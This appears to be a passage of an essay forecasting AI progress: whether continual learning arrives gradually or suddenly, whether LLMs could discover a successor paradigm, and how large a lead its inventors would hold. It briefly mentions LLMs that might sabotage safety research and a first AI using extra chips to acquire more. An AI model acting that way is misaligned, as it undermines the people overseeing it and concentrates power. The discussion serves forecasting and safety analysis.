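The most widely discussed candidate for a new paradigm is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that it will arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers were still improving it five years later.

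Patel expected a laboratory to release something in 2026 it would call continual learning, and thought continual learning at the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He accepted that a complete solution that appeared suddenly could decide the race. But he expected the first version to be partial, and rivals to use it, work out how it was done, and copy it.

The evidence from 2026 so far fits a gradual arrival. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, has opened a platform that retrains publicly available models on user feedback. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller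 models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had independently repeated the work by late November.

The forum essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts and good stored notes could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, LLM companies would absorb continual learning as they absorbed linear attention, and there might be no real entry point for a new paradigm.

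Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about a direct solution. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old knowledge, "totally curable". His new company, Oak Lab, is trying to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. If a single fix removes the main obstacle, progress could be much more sudden than Patel expects.

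Patel's point about rivals concerns who leads, not how fast the frontier moves. Three companies that copy one another every month could still produce a very fast takeoff together. He also expects real AGI to be a bigger event than most people imagine, because billions of copies could pool what they learn on the job. More working copies would have more experience to pool, so continual learning could start behind the incumbent and improve slowly at first, then quickly.

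### If LLMs find their own successor

LLMs might do the research that leads to the next paradigm. Patel finds this "super implausible", because an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. This objection isn't decisive, because a process can produce an ability it lacks. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm by blind trial and error, although it took an enormously long time.

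LLMs can already alter other networks. The Rio Times describes work at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. A change this small probably brought out ability the model already had, and it falls far short of inventing a learning algorithm.

Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, like search engines or programming libraries. He says that even if he is wrong, his concern is what happens after the new paradigm arrives, whether humans or LLMs discover it. A forecaster who worked on *AI 2027* replied that LLMs able to discover the new paradigm could probably also help with safety research, or sabotage it if their goals were bad.

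The starting point would matter less in this case, because AI would already be improving quickly. If AI researchers made the incumbent gain 40 points a year instead of 10, it would go from 150 to 250 in two and a half years without any successor.

### Who would be in front?

The value of a head start depends on how fast the leader is improving:

lead = time rivals need to copy × leader's yearly gain

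If rivals take six months to copy a new paradigm that gains 15 points a year, its inventors lead by 7.5 points. If the paradigm gains 100 points a year, they lead by 50, which is half the distance from human ability to far beyond it. OpenAI's lead of about six and a half months with reasoning models gave it no lasting advantage, but a lead of the same length could be decisive in a fast takeoff.

| Case | Likely leader | What could change this |
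|---|---|---|
| Behind and slow | Several large laboratories | One of them refuses to invest |
| Behind and fast | A large laboratory | The method is cheap and its inventors keep it secret |
| Ahead and slow | The inventors, until larger rivals copy them | Rivals lack the right chips or expertise |
| Ahead and fast | The inventors, even if they are a small group | The method needs a giant cluster |
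| LLMs find the successor | The laboratory with the best AI researchers | The discovery leaks |

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the large laboratories would have the advantage, because they already own the computers any new method would need to scale. A small group could keep the lead only if its method needed little compute, as Byrnes expects, or improved too fast for anyone to copy.

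Publishing the method wouldn't necessarily spread power more evenly. Byrnes thinks that publishing it would make takeoff even faster, and that the first AI to acquire extra chips could use them to acquire more. The leader could choose to go slowly and test each version, but only if it was far ahead and guarded the algorithm very well. Even then, Byrnes expects the leader to gain months at best.
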